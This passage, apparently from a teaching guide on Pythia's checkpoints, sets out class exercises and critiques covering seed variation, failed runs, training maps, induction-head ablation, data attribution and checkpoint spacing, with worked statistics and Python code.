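Van der Wal and colleagues gave the models eight multiple-choice tests and compared the answers of each new run with those of seed 0. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

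κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If both models use each of four answers equally often, *p*ₑ is 0.25. A kappa of 0.7 then means the models agree on 77.5 percent of questions, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 percent.

Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by around step 10,000 and stayed there, which is odd because the models were getting better. Van der Wal and colleagues think the models all pick the same wrong answers early in training. They cite earlier work showing that language models first rely on how common each word is, which would lead every seed to similar choices. Students can test this by counting agreement separately for right and wrong answers. If the explanation holds, shared mistakes should make up much of the agreement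 at step 1,000 and much less of it later.

It also helps to compare a model with its own earlier checkpoints. At step 10,000, a model's answers agreed with its final answers at a kappa of about 0.5, roughly the agreement between two finished models with different seeds. A student who finds that a model's answers changed between two checkpoints can compare their level of agreement with this figure.

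The timing of the fall is approximate because the tests used 27 of the 154 checkpoints, with none between steps 3,000 and 13,000. Every comparison involves seed 0, so the results cover only 9 of the 45 possible pairs of seeds at each model size. If seed 0 were unusual, that would affect all nine.

Probe results were steadier. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes to detect seven kinds of information, such as parts of speech and sentiment. The probes' scores began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000. The curves for different sizes had an average correlation of 0.99, but any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly. The correlation therefore supports a similar overall shape but not identical timing.

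These results don't measure induction heads directly. The paper notes that step 1,000 matches when Olsson and colleagues found induction heads forming, but it did not score the heads in each seed. A class could address this question, which the paper leaves open, by scoring the heads in ten runs of the 70M model. With the 12 checkpoints used earlier, this would require only about 17 GB of downloads.

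### Two runs that went wrong

Accuracy was similar across seeds at every size, except for seeds 3 and 4 at 410M. Both finished more than two standard deviations from the average, and both had loss spikes (sudden increases in the loss) during training.

Two of the ten 410M runs failed, and none of the forty runs at smaller sizes did. A class that picks three of the 410M runs at random has a 53 percent chance of including at least one failed run. The failed runs are a good starting point for students who want to study a failure, but those who want typical runs can leave them out.

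The loss curves are a better first check for bad runs than the two-standard-deviation rule, which is weak with so few runs because the bad ones increase the standard deviation. If three of the ten seeds had failed equally badly, each would be only about 1.5 standard deviations from the average, and none would be flagged.

### Training maps

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for signs of trouble in the weights. They computed 14 statistics from each checkpoint's weights, such as their average size and how much they vary, without testing the model on any text. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats a sequence of measurements as the product of a few unseen states.

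The method uses five states, each with its own typical values of the 14 statistics and its own probabilities of staying in that state or moving to another. An algorithm adjusts these numbers to fit the observed sequences as well as possible, and each checkpoint is then assigned the state that fits it best. The resulting path from state to state is the training map. In a stable run, it is a straight line through states 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The maps of 410M seeds 3 and 4 fork. These runs entered state 2 early, never moved from there to state 3, and later fell back to an earlier state.

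The steps at which the other runs changed state are as follows, with the variation between seeds:

| Model | State 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
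| 410M, without seeds 3 and 4 | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

These figures come from the paper's table, which students should use because the paper's text doesn't match it. The text places the first change around step 1,000 and the next two between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

Some changes of state may not be phase changes. After its first change, the 14M model spends between 33,000 and 36,000 steps in each state. If the statistics drifted at a steady rate, a model with a fixed number of states would also divide the run into segments of similar length. In most sizes, the first change also comes too late to mark the formation of induction heads.

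### Why the maps predict so late

To test whether a map can predict how good the finished model will be, van der Wal and colleagues counted the checkpoints each run spent in each state and used linear regression to predict final accuracy from the counts. For the 410M runs, the counts explained 99 percent of the variation between seeds. The five counts always add up to 154, so the regression has four free inputs and only ten runs to fit. Random inputs would explain about 44 percent of the variation on average. The figures of 41 to 75 percent for 14M, 31M and 70M are therefore weak evidence.

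The 410M result is stronger, but most of it probably comes from recognising one bad run. The paper lists −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3 and between 0.29 and 0.49 for each of the others. It calls these figures regression coefficients, but they add up to zero, as predicted standardised scores would. If they are predicted scores, seed 4 alone accounts for about four fifths of the variation.

The prediction became reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or 84 percent of the run. The paper doesn't explain why, but judging from the table, the likely reason is that the 410M runs don't enter their last state until about step 114,000. That state separates healthy runs from failed ones, and counts taken earlier can't include it. The earlier changes help little because their timing varies by more than 20,000 steps even among healthy runs.

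The failed runs' maps diverged from those of the other runs long before the failed runs' accuracy dropped. But van der Wal and colleagues could recognise the early signs because they already knew how those runs ended. A team deciding at step 50,000 whether to stop a run would not know how it would end.

### An exercise with six separated runs

EleutherAI also released six 160M runs that each differ from the original run in only one way. `pythia-160m-data-seed1` to `-seed3` use different training data but the same initial weights, while `pythia-160m-weight-seed1` to `-seed3` use different initial weights but the same training data. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* page describes these runs, and the paper links to them but does not analyze them.

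These runs can be used to work on Nanda's open problem of whether the initial weights determine which heads form the induction circuit. If they do, runs that start from the same weights should end up with the same induction heads even when they are trained on different text. Unlike Li's weight measures, this test doesn't require knowing what to look for in the weights.

Students should first check that the runs are what their names suggest. This code compares one weight matrix at step 0:

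```python
from transformers import GPTNeoXForCausalLM

def start(name):
    model = GPTNeoXForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
        f"EleutherAI/{name}", revision="step0")
    return model.gpt_neox.layers[0].attention.query_key_value.weight.float()

base = start("pythia-160m")
for kind in ["data", "weight"]:
    for n in [1, 2, 3]:
        other = start(f"pythia-160m-{kind}-seed{n}")
        print(kind, n, (base - other).abs().max().item())
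```

The output should be zero for the three data runs and nonzero for the three weight runs. If it is nonzero for a data run, that run did not start from the original weights, and students can't use it for this exercise.

The exercise then has four parts:

1. Before scoring anything, each student writes down whether the data runs will have the same strongest induction head as the original.
2. Students score all 144 heads at steps 0, 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 143,000 in all seven runs, with the same random strings throughout. That is 56 checkpoints, or about 18 GB.
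3. For each run, they record the strongest induction head and the strongest previous-token head at step 4,000 and again at the end, since heads can lose their roles.
4. They compare the previous-token scores at step 512, when the score is rising fast.

The second part needs attention patterns. If TransformerLens doesn't recognise these models' names, the student can get the patterns from Hugging Face's library by loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` and setting `output_attentions=True`.

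For the third part, suppose the strongest induction head always forms in the same layer. That layer has 12 heads, so a data run has a 1 in 12 chance of matching the original by luck. The chance that at least one of the three runs matches by luck is 23 percent, but the chance that two or more do is only 2 percent. One match is therefore weak evidence that the starting weights matter, while two or three would be good evidence.

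Students need to compare the weight runs differently, because a head's number is only a label and new random weights break any connection between head 6 in one run and head 6 in another. They can compare the layer in which the heads form, but a different head number is expected and isn't evidence about the role of the data.

If none of the data runs match, the starting weights alone don't determine the outcome. The starting weights and data might determine it together, or small differences early in training might grow until the outcome is effectively random.

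The fourth part compares the runs' timing. Based on Li's figures, the previous-token score in the original run rises by about 0.14 per 100 steps before step 512. A run that scores 0.14 lower at step 512 is therefore about 100 steps behind. This is a much finer comparison than looking for the first checkpoint with an induction head.

Students can then compare how much the scores vary between the data runs and between the weight runs. The comparison will be rough because each group has only three runs plus the original. One group's standard deviation would have to be about four times the other's for the difference to be convincing. All three data runs also start from the same weights, so a finding about them might not hold for a different starting point. The nine ordinary 160M seeds show how much the scores vary when both the data order and the starting weights change.

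### Check which model a name refers to

Until 27 February 2026, the `pythia-14m` repository held a model trained on the deduplicated Pile, although its name implied the standard Pile. EleutherAI has since moved that model to `pythia-14m-deduped` and replaced it with one trained on the standard Pile. EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M* card lists the same correction, so both of the smallest models were affected.

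This also affects the published comparison of seeds. According to Pythia Paths, the stored test results for seed 0 at 14M and 31M, dated July 2024, come from the deduplicated models. Seeds 1 to 9 used the standard Pile, so every comparison with seed 0 at those two sizes changes both the seed and the training text. This probably makes the seeds look less alike than they are, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. The results for 70M, 160M and 410M, including the two failed runs, are unaffected.

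A class could fix the comparison by testing the current `pythia-14m`, or by leaving out seed 0 and comparing seeds 1 to 9, which gives 36 pairs. The PolyPythias collection page isn't a reliable guide to the right starting model, because EleutherAI lists the deduplicated versions there for both sizes. EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* card is also out of date and still says that no standard version exists.

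Another risk is that a shared copy predates the correction. The Unity computing cluster at UMass, for example, lists a copy of `pythia-14m` downloaded in April 2025. Students can compare a shared copy's final weights with those of `pythia-14m-deduped` to see which model they have.

Users have reported problems with other models too. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, one person's account of retraining the 2.8B model, reports five successive uploads of the model and some form of corruption in the standard version of the latest three. Ecosyste.ms lists a closed report that the checkpoints at steps 0 and 1 are identical for every Pythia model. This may be because warm-up starts from a learning rate of zero, in which case the first step would leave the weights unchanged. A student who finds no difference between those two checkpoints hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

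Students should use the saved `step0` checkpoint as the control, rather than a new model created from Pythia's configuration. In *Model init does not correspond to paper's (and pre-trained weights') initialization scheme*, jacobpfau reports that Hugging Face's library draws the initial weights differently from EleutherAI's training program.

Hugging Face gives every version of a repository a commit hash, a string of characters that identifies its exact contents. Students can pass this hash as `revision` instead of a branch name such as `step1000` and record it next to each result. The hash will always refer to the same files, even if a correction later points the branch to new ones.

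## Causal tests: removing heads and changing the training data

In its week 9 handout, the Bau Lab calls a circuit "likely necessary" for an ability if the two appear at the same time. But a model learns many things at once early in training, so two of them can appear together without one depending on the other. In this made-up example, a model acquires an induction head between steps 512 and 1,000 and gets better at two tasks over the same stretch:

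| Task | Accuracy at step 512 | Accuracy at step 1,000 | Step 1,000, head removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a random string | 2% | 80% | 10% |
| Closing an open bracket | 5% | 80% | 79% |

A student who looked only at the first two columns would credit the head with both improvements. Removing the head ruins the model's copying but barely affects its ability to close brackets. The model may have learned to close brackets with the help of a previous-token head that formed at about the same time, or just because the learning rate was rising.

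Removing a head shows what a saved checkpoint relies on. To find out what a circuit needs to form, researchers have to change the model's design or training text and train it again.

### Removing a head at each checkpoint

Students can add this test to the induction exercise without downloading anything new:

1. Score every head as before, and pick the one with the highest induction score at step 4,000.
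2. At each checkpoint, run the repeated strings through the intact model and record the loss on the second copy.
3. Run them again, but replace the head's output with its average over all positions and strings. This removes what the output conveyed about particular tokens and keeps the constant part, which later layers may have come to depend on.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second. A positive result means that the model did worse without the head.
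5. Do the same for the other heads in that layer, as controls.

The function below does steps 2 to 4 and reuses the variables from the earlier code:

```python
def ablation_effect(model, tokens, layer, head):
    def replace(z, hook):                  # batch, position, head, width
        z[:, :, head] = z[:, :, head].mean(dim=(0, 1), keepdim=True)
        return z
    name = f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_z"
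    intact = model.loss_fn(model(tokens), tokens, per_token=True)
    logits = model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[(name, replace)])
    damaged = model.loss_fn(logits, tokens, per_token=True)
    return (damaged - intact)[:, n + 1:].mean().item()
```

The 70M model has eight heads per layer, so the other seven heads in the induction head's layer can serve as controls. If removing the induction head raises the loss by 2 nats and removing any of the others raises it by less than 0.1, the effect is specific to that head. If removing any head in the layer raises the loss by about 1 nat, the layer is sensitive to losing any head, and the effect isn't specific to the induction head. It's better to use all seven controls because a single one could be unusual.

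If removing the head at step 2,000 does raise the loss by 2 nats, the model relies on that head to copy strings at that step. The model might still have learned to copy without it, because another head could have done the copying if this one had been missing from the start. The result also doesn't show that the model relies on the head at later checkpoints. In Pythia 1B, one of the two strongest early induction heads had faded to about Xu's threshold by the end of training.

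A small effect is harder to interpret, because several induction heads may perform the same function. Students should also try removing the top three together. If removing each head alone raises the loss by 0.1 nats but removing all three raises it by 1.5 nats, the remaining heads were compensating for the one removed in the single-head tests.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tracked a similar ablation measure through the training of a Pythia-14M model. They gave the model three random tokens A B C, some unrelated text, and then A B again. They set the output of head 3 in layer 3 to zero and recorded how far the score of C dropped. The drop grew over the same steps as the head's induction score, and ranking their normal and altered training runs by either measure gave the same order. This supports using the induction score as a stand-in for the head's effect,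 at least for this head.

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on their small models, testing each one on 10,000 texts. In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning from the start of the phase change until the end of training. Removing most other heads made the in-context-learning score look better. They attribute this to tokens that can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or from the context. When removing a head damages the model's general knowledge, the context has more left to contribute, so the gap between early and late tokens widens.

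They did not run these ablations on their large models, partly because of the compute required. They estimated that the compute needed to remove every head, one at a time, grows with model size to the power 1.33, so a model ten times larger needs about 21 times as much.

### Making induction heads easier to form

The modified architecture that counted against warm-up as the full explanation of the phase change is also a test of whether induction heads cause in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues call it "smeared key". A key is the vector that a position offers for other positions to match against when they decide where to attend. In the modified models, each head mixes every key with the one before it:

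new key at *j* = σ(α) · *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · *k*ⱼ₋₁

The model learns α separately for each head, and σ maps it to between 0 and 1. At σ(α) = 1 the head works normally. At lower values, the key at " Jordan" also contains information about " Michael", so a later " Michael" can attend to " Jordan" directly and a single layer is enough.

The competing explanations predict different results for this experiment. If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models should now go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction.

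This is better evidence than timing alone because Olsson and colleagues changed one thing and the other changed with it. They still rate it as only medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones. A larger model may have other ways to learn from context, and its method could change later in training. The new keys also help with anything that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, not just induction. The experiment therefore shows that the models were limited by their access to such pairs, and induction is the most likely reason.

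A class can't run this test on Pythia's checkpoints because the models were trained with normal keys, and mixing the keys afterwards would only damage them.

### Reading the text between two checkpoints

Because EleutherAI published Pythia's data order, a student can recover exactly what a model processed between two checkpoints. From step 1,000 to step 2,000, that is 1,024,000 sequences. In the project's instructions, Biderman and colleagues describe a tool for this called `batch_viewer.py`:

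1. Download the project's code and the dataset `pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled` from Hugging Face. For the "deduped" models, the dataset is `pile-deduped-pythia-preshuffled`.
2. Join the pieces, 21 for the standard version, with the script `unshard_memmap.py`, and copy the index file into the same folder.
3. Run the viewer with the first and last step:

```sh
python3 utils/batch_viewer.py \
  --start_iteration 1000 --end_iteration 2000 \
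  --load_path path/to/merged/folder/document \
  --save_path path/to/save/folder/ \
  --conf_dir utils/dummy_config.yml
```

4. Load the saved array with NumPy and turn the token numbers back into text with Pythia's tokenizer.

The first step in the instructions calls `hf_hub_download` without naming a file. That function fetches one named file, so students should use `snapshot_download` to get the whole dataset. They should also check that the array has 1,024,000 rows. If it has 1,024 more, the tool has included the batch at the end step.

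The download is the main obstacle. At two bytes per token, 300 billion tokens take up about 600 GB. Downloading them takes 13 hours at 100 megabits per second, and joining the pieces requires another 600 GB of disk space. Biderman and colleagues warn that preparing a similar set of files, which the training program needs, takes over a day. A teacher should do this once, well before the class, and hand out only the batches students need, which come to about 4 GB per thousand steps.

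Students probably won't find an unusual batch that caused the induction heads to form, because EleutherAI shuffled the data, so long stretches of training contain nearly the same mixture. For example, if 5 percent of sequences contain XML, a thousand steps would include about 51,200 such sequences, and chance would typically change that number by only about 220, or 0.4 percent.

### Does the position of a text affect memorisation?

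Shuffling the training data allows one kind of experiment without retraining. Chance decided whether a sequence came early or late in training, so the early and late sequences are like two randomly assigned groups. In the original Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues used this to test whether models memorise late text more. Some of them had expected this because they theorised that a model gradually integrates new information into its general representation of the data, and has had less time to do so with recent text.

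The Pythia team gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. If a sequence's position in the training order makes no difference, the number of memorised sequences per batch should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a constant rate. For the 12B model, the counts in batches of 512 sequences fitted that distribution very well, whether or not the training data had been deduplicated.

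Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation, so a developer can't keep a model from memorising a text by putting it first or last. They still suggest putting sensitive text first, so the developer can find out early whether the model has memorised it.

A good Poisson fit rules out a large effect of position but may not rule out a modest one. Suppose the average number of memorised sequences per batch climbs steadily from 8 at the start of training to 12 at the end. The spread of the counts would be only about 6 percent wider than that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean, which is easy to overlook in a plot that pools all the batches. Plotting the counts against training step would be a more sensitive test.

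Students can do a small version with the final weights. They take 10,000 sequences from the first thousand training steps and 10,000 from the last thousand, and compare how many the model has memorised. If the rate is about 1 percent, each group will have around 100 memorised sequences, and a difference of 30 or more would be worth investigating.

### Swapping pronouns late in training

Biderman and colleagues also changed the training text. They retrained four "deduped" models (70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B) over the last 21 billion tokens, or 7 percent, of training, starting from about step 133,000. They kept the same text in the same order but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also ran a version that changed the last 21 percent, from about step 113,000.

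They then gave the models two tests of gender bias. WinoBias tests which pronoun a model matches with an occupation. The retrained models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often at every size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyping sentence and a less stereotyping version of it. Bias also fell on this test, most clearly in the larger models, although the scores fluctuated widely during training. Performance on LAMBADA, a general test of word prediction, changed little.

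The original run is a very good control because the two runs share everything up to the branching point and differ only in the pronouns after it. The result is good evidence that pronouns seen late in training affect these scores. It is less clear whether the models changed how they connect gender with occupations or just became more likely to write "she" everywhere. Separate WinoBias results for male- and female-stereotyped jobs would help, since a general preference for "she" would lower the stereotype score for the first group and raise it for the second. Both tests also needed adapting because they were not designed for this kind of language model.

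Branching off a run like this requires the checkpoint's optimiser state as well as its weights. The main part of that state is a pair of running averages that Pythia's optimiser, Adam, keeps for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Adam uses these averages to set the size of the next update, so a run resumed without them takes different steps from the original even on identical text.

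As of March 2025, the project page offers optimiser states only for the final step. Biderman and colleagues say they don't host the rest because the files are large and they expect little demand, and they ask anyone who needs them to send an email. At four bytes per number, the optimiser's two averages would take about four times as much space as the published weights, or roughly 95 GB for a single 12B checkpoint. A class that plans to branch off at an intermediate step should check Hugging Face for newer uploads, then write to EleutherAI well in advance.

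If the optimiser states aren't available, students can resume with the averages reset to zero, as long as they do the same for the control. They would train two copies from the same checkpoint, one on the original text and one on the altered text, and compare them with each other instead of with the published run, so that the reset affects both sides of the comparison. For induction heads, it's simpler to start at step 0, because there is no optimiser state to restore and the heads form within the first few thousand steps.

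### Tracing induction heads to training text

Chen and colleagues went a step further and asked which training sequences helped a particular induction head form. They answered this with an influence function, an estimate of how a measurement would change if one training sequence counted slightly more:

influence of sequence *z* = −∇*f* · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*z*)

Here *f* measures the head's performance by how much its output raises the score of the token it should copy in repeated random strings. ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the sequence, which shows how training on it would change the weights. ∇*f* shows which weight changes would improve the head, and H describes how the loss curves in each direction. The influence is positive if training on the sequence changes the weights in a way that improves the head.

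The calculation includes only the head's own weights, which makes it feasible but leaves out indirect effects. For example, a text could help an induction head by improving the previous-token head it relies on, and the score would not include that effect.

They retrained four Pythia sizes with frequent checkpoints and scored every sequence within a chosen range of steps:

| Model | Induction head | Steps | Sequences scored | Sequences masked |
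|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | Layer 3, head 3 | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 31M | Layer 4, head 3 | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 |
| 70M | Layer 4, head 3 | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 160M | Layer 5, head 10 | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 |

The most influential sequences were highly repetitive. Many were XML, LaTeX or computer code, and some were junk, such as one meaningless string of letters repeated over and over.

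Influence scores are only estimates, so Chen and colleagues tested them by retraining the models. In one version they masked the most influential tenth of the sequences, so the model processed them but did not learn from them. This delayed or weakened the induction heads, while masking the same number of random sequences made almost no difference. In another version they inserted extra copies of the influential sequences, and the heads formed sooner than with random insertions. The altered runs eventually reached similar scores, so changing the training data affected the timing of the heads more than whether they formed.

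They plot those effects as curves. For a related experiment they give figures. They had another language model describe the patterns in the influential text and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. They then added the new text to the training data:

| Model | Sequences added | Normal induction score | Score with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
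| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Each gain is about 0.05. These scores come from the end of the chosen range, when the heads were still forming or had only just formed, so the gains probably reflect earlier formation more than a better final head. In the 14M model, the score normally climbs from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5 over about 800 steps, so a gain of 0.05 is a lead of a little over 100 steps. In the 160M model, the gain took surprisingly little text, since 10,000 sequences are only about ten batches.

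Chen and colleagues tested whether any text with repeated phrases would have had the same effect. They added text that matched the influential sequences in repeated word pairs and triples, among other properties, and found that the sequences chosen by influence had a larger effect.

When they altered the training text, the in-context-learning score rose and fell with the induction scores. They call this direct causal evidence that the heads produce in-context learning, which seems too strong. Repetitive text could train any mechanism that uses earlier text, not only induction heads. As in the bracket problem, the two scores could move together because of a common cause, here the training text. They acknowledge that hidden causes remain possible. A more direct test would be to remove the heads from the altered models and check whether the extra in-context learning disappears.

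Heads can also swap roles when the data changes. In the 14M model, altering the data changed each head's score by at most about 0.1. In the 160M model, one induction head's score fell by 0.26 while others got stronger, which is another reason to score every head.

### Evenly spread influence

Chen and colleagues found that a tenth of the sequences accounted for up to half of the total influence, but these were spread evenly over the training steps they examined. They also replaced the influential sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later in training, and the replacements worked too. Induction scores kept rising even when they masked a random 95 percent of the sequences. They conclude that the heads build up steadily as the model sees more text, and that the score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the data.

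That is a useful correction for anyone searching the batches for a trigger, but the even spread is partly a consequence of the method. The published algorithm scores every sequence with the same set of weights, so the score depends on the sequence's text and not on when the model saw it. After shuffling, any property of the text will be spread evenly. The replacement experiment has the same limitation, since the text came from different points in training but the model always received it at the same point. Neither result shows that a sequence has the same effect regardless of when the model sees it.

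### When the same text helps or harms

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the effect does depend on timing. They argue that classical influence functions are unreliable midway through training because the formula assumes the model has settled at a minimum of the loss. This is a fair concern about Chen and colleagues' scores too, although retraining showed that those scores identified text that mattered.

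Lee and colleagues use a Bayesian influence function instead:

influence of *i* on *j* = −Cov(loss on *i*, loss on *j*)

To calculate influence, they start from a checkpoint and make many small random changes to the weights that keep the model close to where it started and good at predicting text. They record the loss on every token for each version. If two tokens' losses tend to rise and fall together, learning one should help with the other, and the influence is negative. Chen and colleagues use the opposite sign, so positive influence is helpful in their work.

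Their theory predicts that influence can peak while a model switches from one solution to another. Suppose two tokens each have a loss of 4 under the old solution and 1 under the new one. If the nearby versions of the model are split evenly between the two solutions, the switch adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 × 3 = 2.25 to the covariance between the tokens' losses. With a split of 90 to 10 it adds only 0.81, and once the switch is complete it adds nothing.

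The first test of the idea used a small network that learns facts about animals and plants. The network learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. Early on, the example "dog" helps it learn about "sparrow", since both are animals. Later, when the network has to tell mammals from birds, "dog" makes "sparrow" harder to learn. Retraining the network with "dog" left out for short periods confirmed that the effect depended on when it was left out.

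In Pythia-14M, the influence between tokens that continue a pair seen earlier in the same text began to change at about step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then declined. The change began well before induction heads appear in Pythia's attention patterns. One possible reason is that common phrases such as "of the" also count as repeated pairs, and a model can learn those without induction. In a retrained 14M model, the influence measured on random strings rose at about the same time as the induction scores.

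Their most informative experiment for this question used a transformer with 3 million parameters. For only 500 steps of each run, they made tokens that continue an earlier pair count four times as much as usual, and they varied when those steps came. All runs had the same initial weights and data order.

| When repeated pairs counted more | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Never | Formed at about step 7,000 |
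| Steps 0–500 or 1,000–1,500 | Formed late, or never became stable |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Formed at about the usual time |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500 | Formed early, by about step 5,000 in the fastest case |

The same extra emphasis delayed the heads or sped them up, depending on when it was applied. Chen and colleagues' results fit with this, because they inserted the extra text into the 14M model's training data at step 900, shortly before its induction score began to climb at about step 1,200. The exact boundaries may not hold elsewhere, because they come from one run per window in one small model. A study of training text should therefore report when the model saw the text as well as what it contained.

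### What a class can run

| Test | What it needs | Suitable for a class? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing heads | Saved checkpoints | Yes, in one session |
| Comparing memorised text | Final weights and two sets of batches | Yes, if the teacher prepares the batches |
| Smeared keys | Training small models from scratch | As a longer project |
| Masking text early in training | Retraining from step 0 | As a longer project with GPUs |
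| Changing text late in training | Optimiser state and retraining | Only with help from EleutherAI, or with reset averages |

Chen and colleagues used about 800 GPU-hours, and calculating influence for the 14M model alone took 11.6 GPU-hours. A class can skip that calculation and choose sequences by how repetitive they are, for example by the share of tokens that complete a pair that appeared earlier in the sequence. The effect will probably be smaller, since matching on repeated pairs had less effect than selecting by influence.

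Such a project needs four runs of the 70M model, each from step 0 to step 2,000 with the same initial weights and data order. One is normal, one masks the most repetitive tenth of the sequences, and two mask different random tenths. At the efficiency of the original training, a run takes about 7 GPU-hours on A100s, or 29 for all four. The difference between the two random runs roughly shows how much the timing varies by chance. If the run without repetitive text falls behind by clearly more than this difference, the missing text is the likely cause.

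## What the gaps between checkpoints hide

A class that trains its own model can save the weights often enough to see a delay of a hundred steps. In the published Pythia runs, a delay that short can fall between two checkpoints and be missed. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In Pythia, that range corresponds to about steps 1,192 to 2,384 and contains only one checkpoint, at step 2,000, so students can inspect the weights at just one of nearly 1,200 steps.

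### Onset intervals

Suppose a student finds no induction head at step 512 and a clear one at step 1,000. A mechanism's onset interval is the span from the last checkpoint without it to the first checkpoint with it. The student should write that the head formed "between steps 512 and 1,000" rather than "at step 1,000", because the checkpoints don't show when in that interval it formed.

The onset interval also depends on the threshold. The previous-token head that Li tracked in Pythia-160M scored 0.37 at step 512, so its onset falls between steps 256 and 512 with a threshold of 0.3, but between steps 512 and 1,000 with a threshold of 0.5. Students should choose the threshold before looking at the curves and report the scores along with the interval.

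Some intervals are much worse than others relative to when they occur:

| Onset interval (steps) | Width in tokens | Latest possible date ÷ earliest |
|---|---|---|
| 256 to 512 | 0.54 billion | 2.0 |
| 512 to 1,000 | 1.02 billion | 2.0 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 2.10 billion | 2.0 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 2.10 billion | 1.5 |
| 10,000 to 11,000 | 2.10 billion | 1.1 |
| 65,000 to 66,000 | 2.10 billion | 1.02 |

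Students can date events up to step 2,000, including the formation of induction heads, only to within a factor of two.

Students can tell which of two mechanisms came first only if their onset intervals don't overlap. If a previous-token head and an induction head are both missing at step 512 and both present at step 1,000, either could have formed first. Intervals can also overlap when two people use different checkpoints. If one person finds that the first mechanism formed between steps 1,000 and 3,000, and another finds that the second formed between steps 2,000 and 3,000, the order is still unknown.

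The speed of a change is even harder to determine. A score of 0.1 at step 1,000 and 0.9 at step 2,000 fits a jump over 20 steps as well as a steady climb over 1,000. The two checkpoints show that most of the rise took at most 1,000 steps, but they give no minimum. A checkpoint where the score is partway up is more informative. If the previous-token head had formed in just 20 steps, at a random moment between steps 256 and 1,000, step 512 would have had only about a 3 percent chance of falling during the change. In both models that Li measured, the score was partway up at that step, so a slower rise is much more likely.

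A change that reverses before the next checkpoint leaves no visible trace at all.

### Checking the Neural Mechanics handout

The Bau Lab's example list gives steps 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000. Pythia has no checkpoints at steps 100 and 300. None of the listed steps falls within Olsson and colleagues' window, between steps 1,192 and 2,384, so a student who follows the list would see the whole window as one change between steps 1,000 and 3,000.

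A better list for induction heads would be steps 0, 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000. Its ten checkpoints are within the lab's limit of 8 to 15, and five of them are from step 512 through step 4,000.

The handout also gives a timeline for the induction circuit, which it attributes to Olsson and colleagues. Here it is in Pythia's steps:

| Event in the handout | Tokens | Pythia step | Nearest checkpoints on either side |
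|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads form | 1.5 billion | 715 | 512 and 1,000 |
| Induction heads begin to form | 2.0 billion | 954 | 512 and 1,000 |
| The two kinds of head connect | 2.2 billion | 1,049 | 1,000 and 2,000 |
| The full circuit works | 2.5 billion | 1,192 | 1,000 and 2,000 |

Only the checkpoint at step 1,000 falls within this timeline, so even if the dates were exactly right for Pythia, students couldn't check whether previous-token heads formed before induction heads, or whether the connection formed before the working circuit.

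The timing doesn't match Olsson and colleagues' main account either. The handout says the model's gain from context levels off after 2.5 billion tokens, but in the paper its rapid growth begins at that point and continues until about 5 billion. A student who trusted the handout could think a typical model was developing late.

Part of the confusion may come from the paper's technical details, where Olsson and colleagues give a different range for the phase change in the small models, about 1 to 3 billion tokens. (If the dash is lost, this reads "13 billion", which can't be right because those runs ended at about 10 billion.) In Pythia, that range would be steps 477 to 1,431, with checkpoints at 512 and 1,000. The handout's dates fit inside it, but Olsson and colleagues don't divide the change into the handout's four stages.

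The third stage itself is also doubtful. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues reverse-engineered, an induction head needs a previous-token head to find its target. So the two heads must be connected by the time the induction head works, not some 200 million tokens after it starts to form. Olsson and colleagues calculate a separate measure of this connection from the weights, and a class with dense checkpoints could use a similar measure to test the order.

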